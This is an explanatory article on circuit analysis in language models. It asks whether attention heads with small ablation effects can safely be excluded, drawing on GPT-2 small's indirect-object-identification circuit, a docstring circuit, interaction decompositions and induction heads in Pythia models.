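# Whether small attention-head contributions can be ignored in circuit analysis

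## What does it mean to leave an attention head out of a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. For language models, much of this work is circuit analysis. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour and looks for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that produces the behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which carry information from one word of the text to another. Even a small model has over a hundred heads, and a circuit that included them all would explain very little, so researchers leave most of them out.

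A frequently used example in this literature comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues included 26 of these 144 heads in their circuit and left out the other 118.

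GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but its IOI circuit is still used as an example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published circuit as an outside test for a measure developed on models about a hundred times larger, because other researchers had already established what each head does.

### What one head computes

GPT-2 small is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that works on one token position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions.

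At each position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back, so a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

A single head does two separable things. It first settles where to look. For the current position $i$ it computes a query vector, compares this with a key vector from each position up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The other job is copying. The head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ at each position by two learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds up the results according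 to the weights:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In the example, a head at the final token "to" might place most of its attention on "Mary". If its matrices pass names through mostly intact, it adds something like "Mary" to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next word.

Textbooks describe attention as stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing the outputs. We can therefore treat one head's contribution as separate and remove it while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

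Attention heads are independent of one another only within a layer. A head in layer 9 reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of layers 0 to 8, and if one of those outputs changes, the layer 9 head may attend to different positions or copy different information. The effect of removing several heads together therefore may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, even though their outputs are added together in the stream.

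### Measuring what a head contributes

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and computes the tokens' probabilities from these logits. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

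Many components help the model recognise that the text is English, or that a name should come next, and these raise "Mary" and "John" together. The subtraction cancels this shared effect and leaves only what favours one name over the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the measure partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

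There are two ways to ask how much one head matters to this number. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit difference without passing through any later component. The final residual stream is a sum, and if one holds fixed the scale factor $\sigma$ of the normalisation step before the logits, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term per component. For a head with output $h$ at the final position, that term is

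$$\frac{h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the directions in the stream that the model reads off as the scores for the two names.

The total effect is the whole change in the logit difference when a researcher replaces the head's output and lets every later component react. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, put the distinction in causal terms. To get a direct effect, one changes the head and resets everything else to the value it had in the original run. To get a total effect, one changes the head and resets nothing. (Wang and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the direct effect, which also counts routes from the head through later MLPs, though not through later heads.)

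The two numbers can differ greatly. Only a component that writes at the final position can have a direct effect. A head that writes at the second "John" must act through a later head that carries the result to the end of the sentence. Even a head that writes at the final position may act mainly by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 with those from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Yet all the heads with large direct effects are in layers 9 to 11.

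### Three things to put in a head's place

Both measurements require removing a head's output and putting something else in its place. This is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset disrupts their computation. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

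Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output on one other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete only what varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. If a head's output always indicates that a name comes next, that information remains and only the identity of the name is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer replacements taken from a second prompt, because the experimenter can then choose exactly which fact to change and the model's activations stay closer to normal. However, a single substitute prompt adds noise, because its incidental features also affect the result. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and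 needed to average over them.

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging each head's output over what they call ABC prompts. These use the same 15 sentence templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. The average would still contain that fact, which is half the solution. They also averaged separately for each template, since the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

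### The 26 heads

The published circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards, first looking for the heads with the largest direct effects on the logits, then for the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input. The circuit has seven classes of heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

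| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the previous-token heads' record to find the word after the first "John", and supply the same position signal |
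| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final token, pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" as well, but push its score down |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model, and more when the name movers are ablated |

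The evidence behind the rows is uneven. It is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also list checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time. They call three of those heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are so diffuse, but included them because they affect the S-inhibition heads by a secondary route.

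### What happens to the other 118

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model on IOI prompts with the circuit's heads working normally and everything outside the circuit held at its mean. An excluded head still adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, but for a given template the vector is the same whichever names the sentence contains, so it carries no information about who gave the drink to whom. Later components compute on the altered stream, and the researcher then measures the logit difference again.

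How close the result comes to that of the full model is the circuit's faithfulness. With $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model $M$ and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit $C$ alone, Wang and colleagues report a gap of

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

against $F(M) = 3.56$. The circuit alone thus reaches about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's score. That figure is the main published support for leaving the other heads out.

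The test was stricter than "26 heads on, 118 off" suggests. The circuit specifies heads at particular token positions, and Wang and colleagues ablated the circuit's heads at all other positions. A name mover, for instance, was left intact only at the final token. The circuit therefore includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. But the test was lenient about MLPs, since it left all of them intact. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit describes what the heads do when the MLPs are working normally.

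The 87% is also an average, and it changes with the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues re-ran the test and found that the circuit does much better or much worse than the average on many individual prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points.

This experiment also tests all the excluded heads at once. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which replaces one component at a time to see which seem involved, from confirmatory patching, which replaces everything outside a proposed circuit to check that the behaviour survives. Researchers mostly use exploratory patching to decide what to leave out and confirmatory patching to defend that decision. A head can look unimportant when it is replaced alone, while all its neighbours are still working, and the later joint test returns a single number for the whole excluded set, so the missing 0.46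 can't be attributed to any particular head.

A different test can give a very different count. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on one IOI prompt and replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from another prompt, to see which sets of heads carry the answer across. They checked all 144 heads and found that no single head or pair was enough, but a set of three was. This is consistent with a circuit of 26 heads, because the outputs of late heads already include the results of earlier ones. The test therefore doesn't count the earlier heads, even though the model needs them to produce the answer.

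In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues checked that each of the 26 heads changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once a suitable set of other heads has been ablated. The weakest, 9.0 and 11.9, only just pass. With the name movers, negative name movers and most of the backups already ablated, removing either head lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not interpret irrelevant components, but that "the individual contribution of some attention heads is small".

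They wrote this about heads inside the circuit, but it applies at least as much to heads outside it. When they picked the backup name movers, they kept heads with a direct effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Nothing suggests that a head just below the cut-off differs in kind from one just above it. The position to be examined is therefore that it is safe to exclude a head that plays no part in the behaviour, but that excluding heads with individually small effects may leave a gap in the explanation, since some of them may play a part.

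## Does a small effect show that a head is irrelevant?

Later heads depend on earlier ones, so the effect of removing a head varies with which other heads are already missing. To interpret a low score, we need to know which heads were missing when it was measured.

Write $Y(M)$ for the average logit difference with the set of heads $M$ ablated, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ belongs to the intact model, the one with nothing removed. The conditional effect of a head $u$, given that the heads in $M$ have already gone, is

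$$d(u \mid M) = Y(M) - Y(M \cup \{u\})$$

It is positive when losing $u$ makes the answer worse. The ordinary single-head score is $d(u \mid \varnothing)$, the case where $M$ is empty.

A head $u$ is negligible at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $|d(u \mid M)| \le \varepsilon$ for every set $M$ of other heads. This is a much stronger condition than a low score. In GPT-2 small, each head has 143 others, which form about $10^{43}$ sets, and an ordinary score covers only one of them. Checking them all is infeasible, but the definition gives a standard for judging weaker evidence. Whether a head is negligible also depends on the behaviour, the set of prompts and the kind of ablation. A head that is negligible for IOI may have large effects on other text.

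### What negligible heads cost together

Suppose a researcher drops $k$ heads, all negligible at tolerance $\varepsilon$. Removing them one at a time gives

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{u_1,\dots,u_k\}) = d(u_1 \mid \varnothing) + d(u_2 \mid \{u_1\}) + \dots + d(u_k \mid \{u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}\})$$

because every intermediate value of $Y$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. No term on the right is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, so the whole removal changes the score by at most $k\varepsilon$. The same argument works if some other set of heads was missing from the start, so the limit also holds in a damaged model.

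Single-head scores don't support this argument because they give only the first term of the sum. Nobody has measured the effects that make up the other $k-1$ terms.

Even when the definition is satisfied, the limit can be well above the actual total effect. With a tolerance of 0.02 logits, if all 118 heads outside the IOI circuit push the same way, dropping them lowers the score by up to $118 \times 0.02 = 2.36$ logits, about two thirds of the full model's 3.56. If each head instead shifts the score by 0.02 in a random direction, independently, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is $\sqrt{118} \times 0.02$, or about 0.22. Independence is a strong assumption for heads trained together on the same objective, and even a slight imbalance matters. If 60% of the heads push one way and 40% the other, the net loss is about 0.47, close to the 0.46 that the IOI circuit left unexplained.

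One response is to set a single tolerance for the whole excluded group. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for small vision models. They count a circuit as faithful if its output stays within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the full model's for every input in a stated region. This avoids multiplying a per-head limit by $k$, but the test has to remove everything outside the circuit at once. To get the same assurance from per-head limits, keeping the total loss from 118 heads under 0.1 logits, each head's effect would have to stay below about 0.0008. Experiments don't usually resolve effects that small. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored the 26 heads of the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the narrowest 95% confidence interval on a single-head ablation score was ±0.007.

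### Four ways to get a low score

Some invented cases show how little a low score settles. In each, the numbers are changes in the logit difference.

| Case | Remove one head alone | Remove the whole group | Negligible at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, each adding 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes, each of them |
| Two heads, either of which suffices | 0 | 1 | No |
| One head, +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest | 0 on average | 0 on average | Only on average |
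| One head that does nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The ten adding heads satisfy the definition because each contributes 0.1 regardless of what else is removed. Removing all ten has a combined effect exactly equal to the $k\varepsilon$ limit. The only problem here is that the small effects add up, which a researcher will see by summing the scores.

Adding up the scores of the two redundant heads doesn't reveal their effect. Each head scores 0 because the other is still there, so the sum is also 0. The effect appears only when $M$ contains the other head, in which case $d(u \mid M)$ is 1.

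The third head has large effects that cancel out in the average. Suppose the intact model favours the right name by 0.5 on every prompt. Without this head, it favours the right name by 1.5 on half the prompts and the wrong name by 0.5 on the other half. The mean is still 0.5, but the model now gets half its answers wrong. To rule this out, researchers need to apply the tolerance to each prompt separately or to the mean absolute effect.

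Only the last head is irrelevant, and on an average single-head score it looks the same as the second and third cases.

Removing components one at a time can also make unnecessary components look essential. Hadad and colleagues give an example using XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Their full toy model returns its second input, $x_2$. One circuit for it has three components: one supplies $x_2$, and the other two each supply $x_1$ and cancel out. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, but removing both that supply $x_1$ leaves the circuit correct. They call a circuit "locally minimal" if no single component can be removed without breaking it, and "subset-minimal" if no set of components can be.

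David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation holds that an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each sufficient for an event, it depends on neither, since either one would have produced it without the other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited this theory and its limitation, because an ablation tests whether a model's behavior would change without a component. Researchers who ablate one component at a time will therefore systematically miss redundant causes.

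Mueller raises a second difficulty. A component can affect an intermediate step that matters, even though removing the component leaves the output unchanged. This is possible because dependence isn't always transitive. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen.

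Mueller found something like this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature (a direction in the model's activations, extracted by a separate network) that promotes the next number, but the circuit showed no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the search, scoring effects on that feature instead of on the output. The new search found detectors of single numbers in layer 0, of number sequences in layer 1 and of increasing sequences in layer 2. It also found features that respond to citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the behaviour. Mueller labelled the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote. Still, a component with a negligible effect on the logit difference may still matter for explaining how the model arrives at it.

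### Splitting a joint removal into its parts

The toy cases differ in where the cost of a joint removal comes from, and there is an exact way to write this down. Let $E(M) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(M)$ be the cost of removing the set $M$ all at once. For two heads, define the interaction as whatever the separate costs leave over:

$$I(\{u,v\}) = E(\{u,v\}) - E(\{u\}) - E(\{v\})$$

For three heads, subtract the three single costs and the three pairwise interactions from the joint cost, and the remainder is the three-way interaction. Continuing like this gives the Möbius decomposition, named after a standard result in combinatorics:

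$$E(M) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subseteq M} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, E(A)$$

A set with one member contributes its ordinary score, $I(\{u\}) = d(u \mid \varnothing)$. The formula is exact, requires no assumption about how the model works, and holds for any set of removable components.

For the ten adding heads, each single-head term is 0.1 and every interaction term is 0. For the redundant pair, both single-head terms are 0 and the pairwise term is 1. If there are three heads and any one of them is enough, the single-head and pairwise terms are all 0 and the three-way term is 1, so even a researcher who tests every pair will find nothing. The number of terms grows too fast for anyone to measure them all. For example, 118 heads have 6,903 pairs and more than $10^{35}$ terms in total.

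A positive pairwise term indicates that two components compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such a case among the MLPs of GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Ablating one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, so the interaction is +0.216.

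The term is negative when one component feeds another, because after the first has gone the second has less to work with. In the IOI circuit, induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6 cost 1.082 and 1.214 when removed separately. Their interaction is −0.503, so removing both costs about 1.79, well short of the sum. (Circuit researchers call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and use ADDER gates for contributions that simply add.)

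### What records from the intact model can't reveal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of scores can't find redundant heads without ablating other heads too, which would have saved a lot of work. These scores use three facts about each head in the intact model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the head alone. The paper's first proposition is that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can match on all three, so any score computed from these facts must rate the two heads the same.

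The proof is a toy model. Let $q$ be 1 while the main heads are working and 0 once they are removed. Let $a_b$ be the activity of a backup head, normally 1, and 0 if it is ablated. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is a shift towards the right answer. There is also an irrelevant head, whose activity is 1 but which appears nowhere in the formula.

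In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. The irrelevant head also has zero ablation effect and zero derivative. If the main heads are removed, the bracket becomes $a_b$, which is 1, so the output stays the same. Ablating the backup as well then reduces the output by $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

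The proposition applies only to facts recorded for each head separately. In the toy model, the mixed derivative with respect to $q$ and $a_b$ is $-w$, which is not zero, so a measurement on pairs would reveal the backup without removing any head. Real backups also aren't perfectly dormant. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that the correlation between a head's output size and that of the name movers identifies the documented backups nearly as well as their own removal-based method (0.93 against 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). The proposition does establish that a zero score does not imply that a head is irrelevant, whether the score comes from a gradient or an ablation.

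Their second proposition describes what one gains by removing a set of heads $S$ first. In the notation used here, where $E$ measures the logit difference (they work with the whole vector of logits), it reads

$$d(u \mid S) - d(u \mid \varnothing) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

The change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the heads that were removed. This follows from expanding both values of $E$ in $d(u \mid S) = E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S)$ with the Möbius formula. Every term that doesn't involve $u$ appears in both expansions and cancels, leaving $u$'s own score plus its interactions with members of $S$.

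With the three name movers as $S$, each candidate head has seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring the head's effect before and after removing $S$ is enough to find their sum, without measuring each one separately. These interactions are large in practice. Gong and colleagues found a total loss of 0.67 logits when they removed the eleven name movers and backup name movers one at a time and added up the results, and a loss of 1.30 logits when they removed all of them together.

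Removing more heads doesn't always reveal more, because the result is a sum in which positive and negative interactions can cancel. Suppose a backup head $u$ can stand in for head $p$, and both need a signal from an earlier head $q$. Removing $p$ alone makes the behavior depend entirely on $u$. Removing $q$ as well leaves $u$ with nothing to copy, so $u$ again has no effect. A researcher who removed $p$ and $q$ together would see no change in $u$'s effect and might well conclude that $u$ was irrelevant. This is why the definition of a negligible head uses "every set" rather than "the set of all the important heads".

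### Interactions inside a single score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interactions affect a head's score even when a researcher removes only that head, at least when the replacement comes from a second prompt.

There are two ways to use a second prompt. Noising is resample ablation: the researcher runs the normal ("clean") prompt with the head's output taken from a corrupted one, here a prompt with three unrelated names. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and puts in the head's clean output, to see how much of the right answer it restores. Write $\Phi(r,h)$ for the logit difference when the head's output is $h$ and everything that bypasses the head carries $r$, with primes for the values on the corrupted prompt. Then

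$$\underbrace{\Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h')}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{\Phi(r',h) - \Phi(r',h')}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{INT}$$

The last term, INT, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. The equation is true by definition, and one could just as well start from the noising score, in which case denoising would contain the interaction with its sign reversed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat denoising as the purer score because it isolates the paths that run through the head, with everything around the head held at its corrupted value.

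The two scores agree when the interaction is zero. This happens if the second prompt leaves either the head's output or the rest of the stream unchanged, or if the later layers respond additively, so that the effect of changing both is the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Otherwise, the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the head's output changes, how much the rest of the stream changes, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four cases. A real transformer always has some curvature, which comes from the softmax in attention, the normalisation steps and the MLPs.

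Similar prompts should therefore give small interactions, and the results roughly match this prediction. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.989. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

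But choosing very similar prompts can also hide a head's contribution. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition change little. Under that corruption, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising score, whereas head 5.5 ranks second under the unrelated-names corruption.

The IOI scores with unrelated names show how far apart the two measurements can be.

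| Head | Class | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.000 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | −0.024 | 0.076 |

Head 9.9 restores more of the right answer than any other head, but removing it from a working model lowers the score by less than 0.3 logits. Removing 9.6 even improves the score. Heads 5.5 and 3.0, by contrast, matter in a working model but restore almost nothing by themselves, because their signal is only useful to later heads that are handling a prompt with a repeated name. A researcher who relied on either column alone would discard heads that rank near the top of the other. Both columns also show averages. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompts is larger than the absolute value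 of its mean, so many of them partly resemble the toy head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

The gap between the two columns doesn't reliably identify the backups, even though a head that others cover for should look weak under noising and strong under denoising. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all show that gap, yet ablating the three name movers changes their effects by less than 0.02. Head 10.2 has a small gap, but the same ablation raises its effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 has practically no gap, and it goes from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that a per-head score can't identify these relationships and that finding them requires ablating the groups. They suggest using the interaction values to decide where to look, but add that the values were readable on IOI partly because earlier work had already sorted its heads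 into distinct roles.

They also applied the decomposition to the 118 heads outside the circuit as a group. With the circuit intact, ablating the group lowers the logit difference by 1.44. (Wang and colleagues' gap of 0.46 came from mean ablation, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) With the circuit already ablated, ablating the group raises the logit difference by 1.08. The group therefore favours the right name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head in the model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, so the pattern is not due to a few odd prompts.

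The 1.44 logits average about 0.012 per excluded head, which most researchers would ignore. By the $k\varepsilon$ limit, the 118 heads can't all be negligible at any tolerance below that average. But the ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the circuit's heads imply that seven of the top 26 heads are outside the circuit, and each of those seven must score at least 0.059 when removed alone. Part of the 1.44 therefore comes from these seven moderately important heads, and we can't determine from the group total how much the other 111 contribute.

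## How much can many small contributions add up to?

Ablating all 118 heads outside the IOI circuit measures their combined effect. A researcher can also start with only the circuit active and restore the omitted heads a few at a time. In 2023, two researchers supervised by Neel Nanda did this with a much smaller model. They found that a few minor heads added a lot, and that the circuit matched the full model's score while still missing part of the computation.

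### The docstring circuit

The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and it learned from English text and Python code. Python programmers often put a docstring under the first line of a function to describe its arguments in order, each on a line starting with ":param". If the first line names the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next word after ":param" should be "files". The researchers used random words as argument names, and the model chose the right one about 75% of the time.

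The model could get the answer by counting the docstring lines, by ruling out names that the docstring has already used, or by finding the last-described argument in the function's first line and taking the one after it. To isolate the third method, the researchers added extra arguments to the first line, which made the other two fail. On this harder version, the model chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

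The docstring circuit has eight heads. Here, B is the argument that the docstring has just described, and C is the one that should come next. In the function's first line, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass the identity of B to the comma after it and then to C, so the position of C holds a record that B came before it. In the docstring, heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 (which has a different role here) locate B again and move its identity to the final token. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then attend to the position with the matching record, which is C, and copy C to the output.

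The other two heads support the rest of the circuit. Head 0.5 mostly converts each word into a form that later heads can use. Head 1.2 slightly reduces the attention that heads 3.0 and 3.6 give to names in the docstring. Replacing its output there lowers the logit difference by 0.12, which is about a quarter of the full model's average of 0.5 on this task.

The researchers tested the circuit by resample-ablating every head outside it and counting how often the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They then added heads to the circuit and removed heads from the full model.

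| Heads left working | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The eight circuit heads | 42% |
| The same, plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The same, plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The full model beats guessing by 39 points, and the eight heads alone beat it by 25. Heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 add another 16 points, about two fifths of the full model's margin. The researchers had noticed 0.1 and 2.3 in their patching results and set them aside as inessential. Head 2.3, for instance, attends to all the arguments in the function's first line without picking out the right one. They found that each further head after these three added only a small gain.

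These figures are rough because the researchers used batches of 50 prompts. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so the gain from head 1.0 amounts to three prompts.

### Why matching the full model was not enough

The eleven-head circuit gets 58% of answers right, compared with 56% for the full model, but it leaves out heads 0.0 and 2.2, which make the full model worse at this task. Removing those two heads from the full model raises its score to 72%. Then removing everything else outside the circuit lowers the score to 58%. Comparing only the circuit with the full model would miss both changes, because the 16-point gain and the 14-point loss nearly cancel.

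Circuit researchers have a stricter criterion called completeness. A circuit is complete if it still matches the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Here, removing 0.0 and 2.2 leaves the circuit at 58%, since it never contained them, and puts the full model at 72%. The other omitted heads therefore account for 14 points together, even though each one the researchers tried adding made little difference.

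The $k\varepsilon$ limit allows for the worst case, in which all the omitted effects have the same sign. A measured total gives no such guarantee, because large effects of opposite sign can cancel to nearly zero. Choosing circuits by score is also risky, because dropping harmful heads improves the score. A search for the best-scoring circuit will therefore tend to leave them out, even though they help explain why the full model gets 44% of its answers wrong.

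### Two necessary heads that patching missed

Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are in the circuit, but neither appeared in the main patching results. The researchers used three kinds of corrupted prompt, which changed C in the function's first line, the arguments before C, or the names in the docstring. Resample ablation removes only what differs between the original and corrupted prompts, so it misses a head that writes the same vector on both, even if that vector is important.

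Head 0.2 marks words that come directly after ":param", and all three corruptions leave ":param" in place. Head 0.4 supplies information about position. It spreads its attention over the text so far, so the share on the first token shrinks as the text gets longer. Head 1.4 uses this to attend more to the latest docstring line than to earlier ones. Changing the argument names doesn't change their positions, so the relevant part of head 0.4's output stays the same.

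The researchers found both heads by other means. For head 0.2, they replaced the ":param" itself and looked for a layer 0 head that attends to the previous token, though they were less confident about this head. For head 0.4, they swapped its attention patterns between two docstring lines, and head 1.4 switched its preference to the earlier line.

Both heads are in layer 0, so they read the text before any other head has written to the residual stream, and ablating other heads can't change their output. Their conditional effects under these three corruptions are therefore close to zero whatever else is ablated. They count as negligible for this kind of ablation, but the model still depends on them.

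The same problem affects the 42% score. If the replacement outputs come from other docstring prompts, any omitted head that writes the same thing on every docstring prompt still writes it after being ablated. The eight heads may therefore rely on heads outside the circuit. The researchers thought there might be more such heads, and that finding them would require prompts other than docstrings.

### Do larger models spread induction over more heads?

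In the docstring model, a few minor heads accounted for the difference. Larger models have more heads to share a function. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports an example from several models it tested for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. In each test sequence of random tokens, some token A is followed by B. When A appears again later, the model should predict B.

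Pythia 410M, a model with 384 heads, does this correctly only 3.7% of the time, though that is still far above chance because the random tokens come from a set of 9,900. Xu tried three ways of choosing which heads to ablate.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | |
| Six heads with the most varied outputs over the course of training | 2.1% | 43% |
| Three heads whose strongest or second-strongest attention pattern is induction | 0.85% | 77% |
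| All eleven heads that strongly attend to the right position | 0.0% | 100% |

In the last row, "strongly" means at least 50 times the attention the position would get if the head attended evenly to the whole text. A model with 124 million parameters had six heads that attended this strongly. Its strongest head reached 681 times the even share, compared with 203 times for the strongest head in Pythia 410M. Xu concludes that the larger model has the same total induction signal, spread over more but weaker heads.

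The experiment shows that the first two choices missed part of the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism is spread across the eleven heads. Ablating just one of them, 11.14, halves the accuracy, and three well-chosen heads account for 77% of it. An accuracy of zero also doesn't prove that every ablated head contributed, since breaking one necessary step is enough to cause it. Xu picked the threshold of 50 because ablating every head above it brought this model to zero, so the 100% partly results from how the threshold was set.

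The evidence for the claim about larger models is weaker. At the same threshold, three models with about a billion active parameters have only three or four induction heads each, and in one of them, OLMo 1B, ablating two heads lowers accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%. Pythia 1B is larger than Pythia 410M but has only 128 heads, so a model with more parameters doesn't always have more heads. Each of these models also comes from a single training run. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds, the resulting models used different heads for the same task, in some cases in different layers.

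When accuracy is this low, it can also vary unpredictably with the choice of ablated heads. In one control experiment on Pythia 1B, Xu ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers as the induction heads, and accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random choices gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu found no explanation. A single preprint with these controls supports the claim that Pythia 410M uses more induction heads than a narrow search finds, but it doesn't establish that functions generally spread out as models grow.

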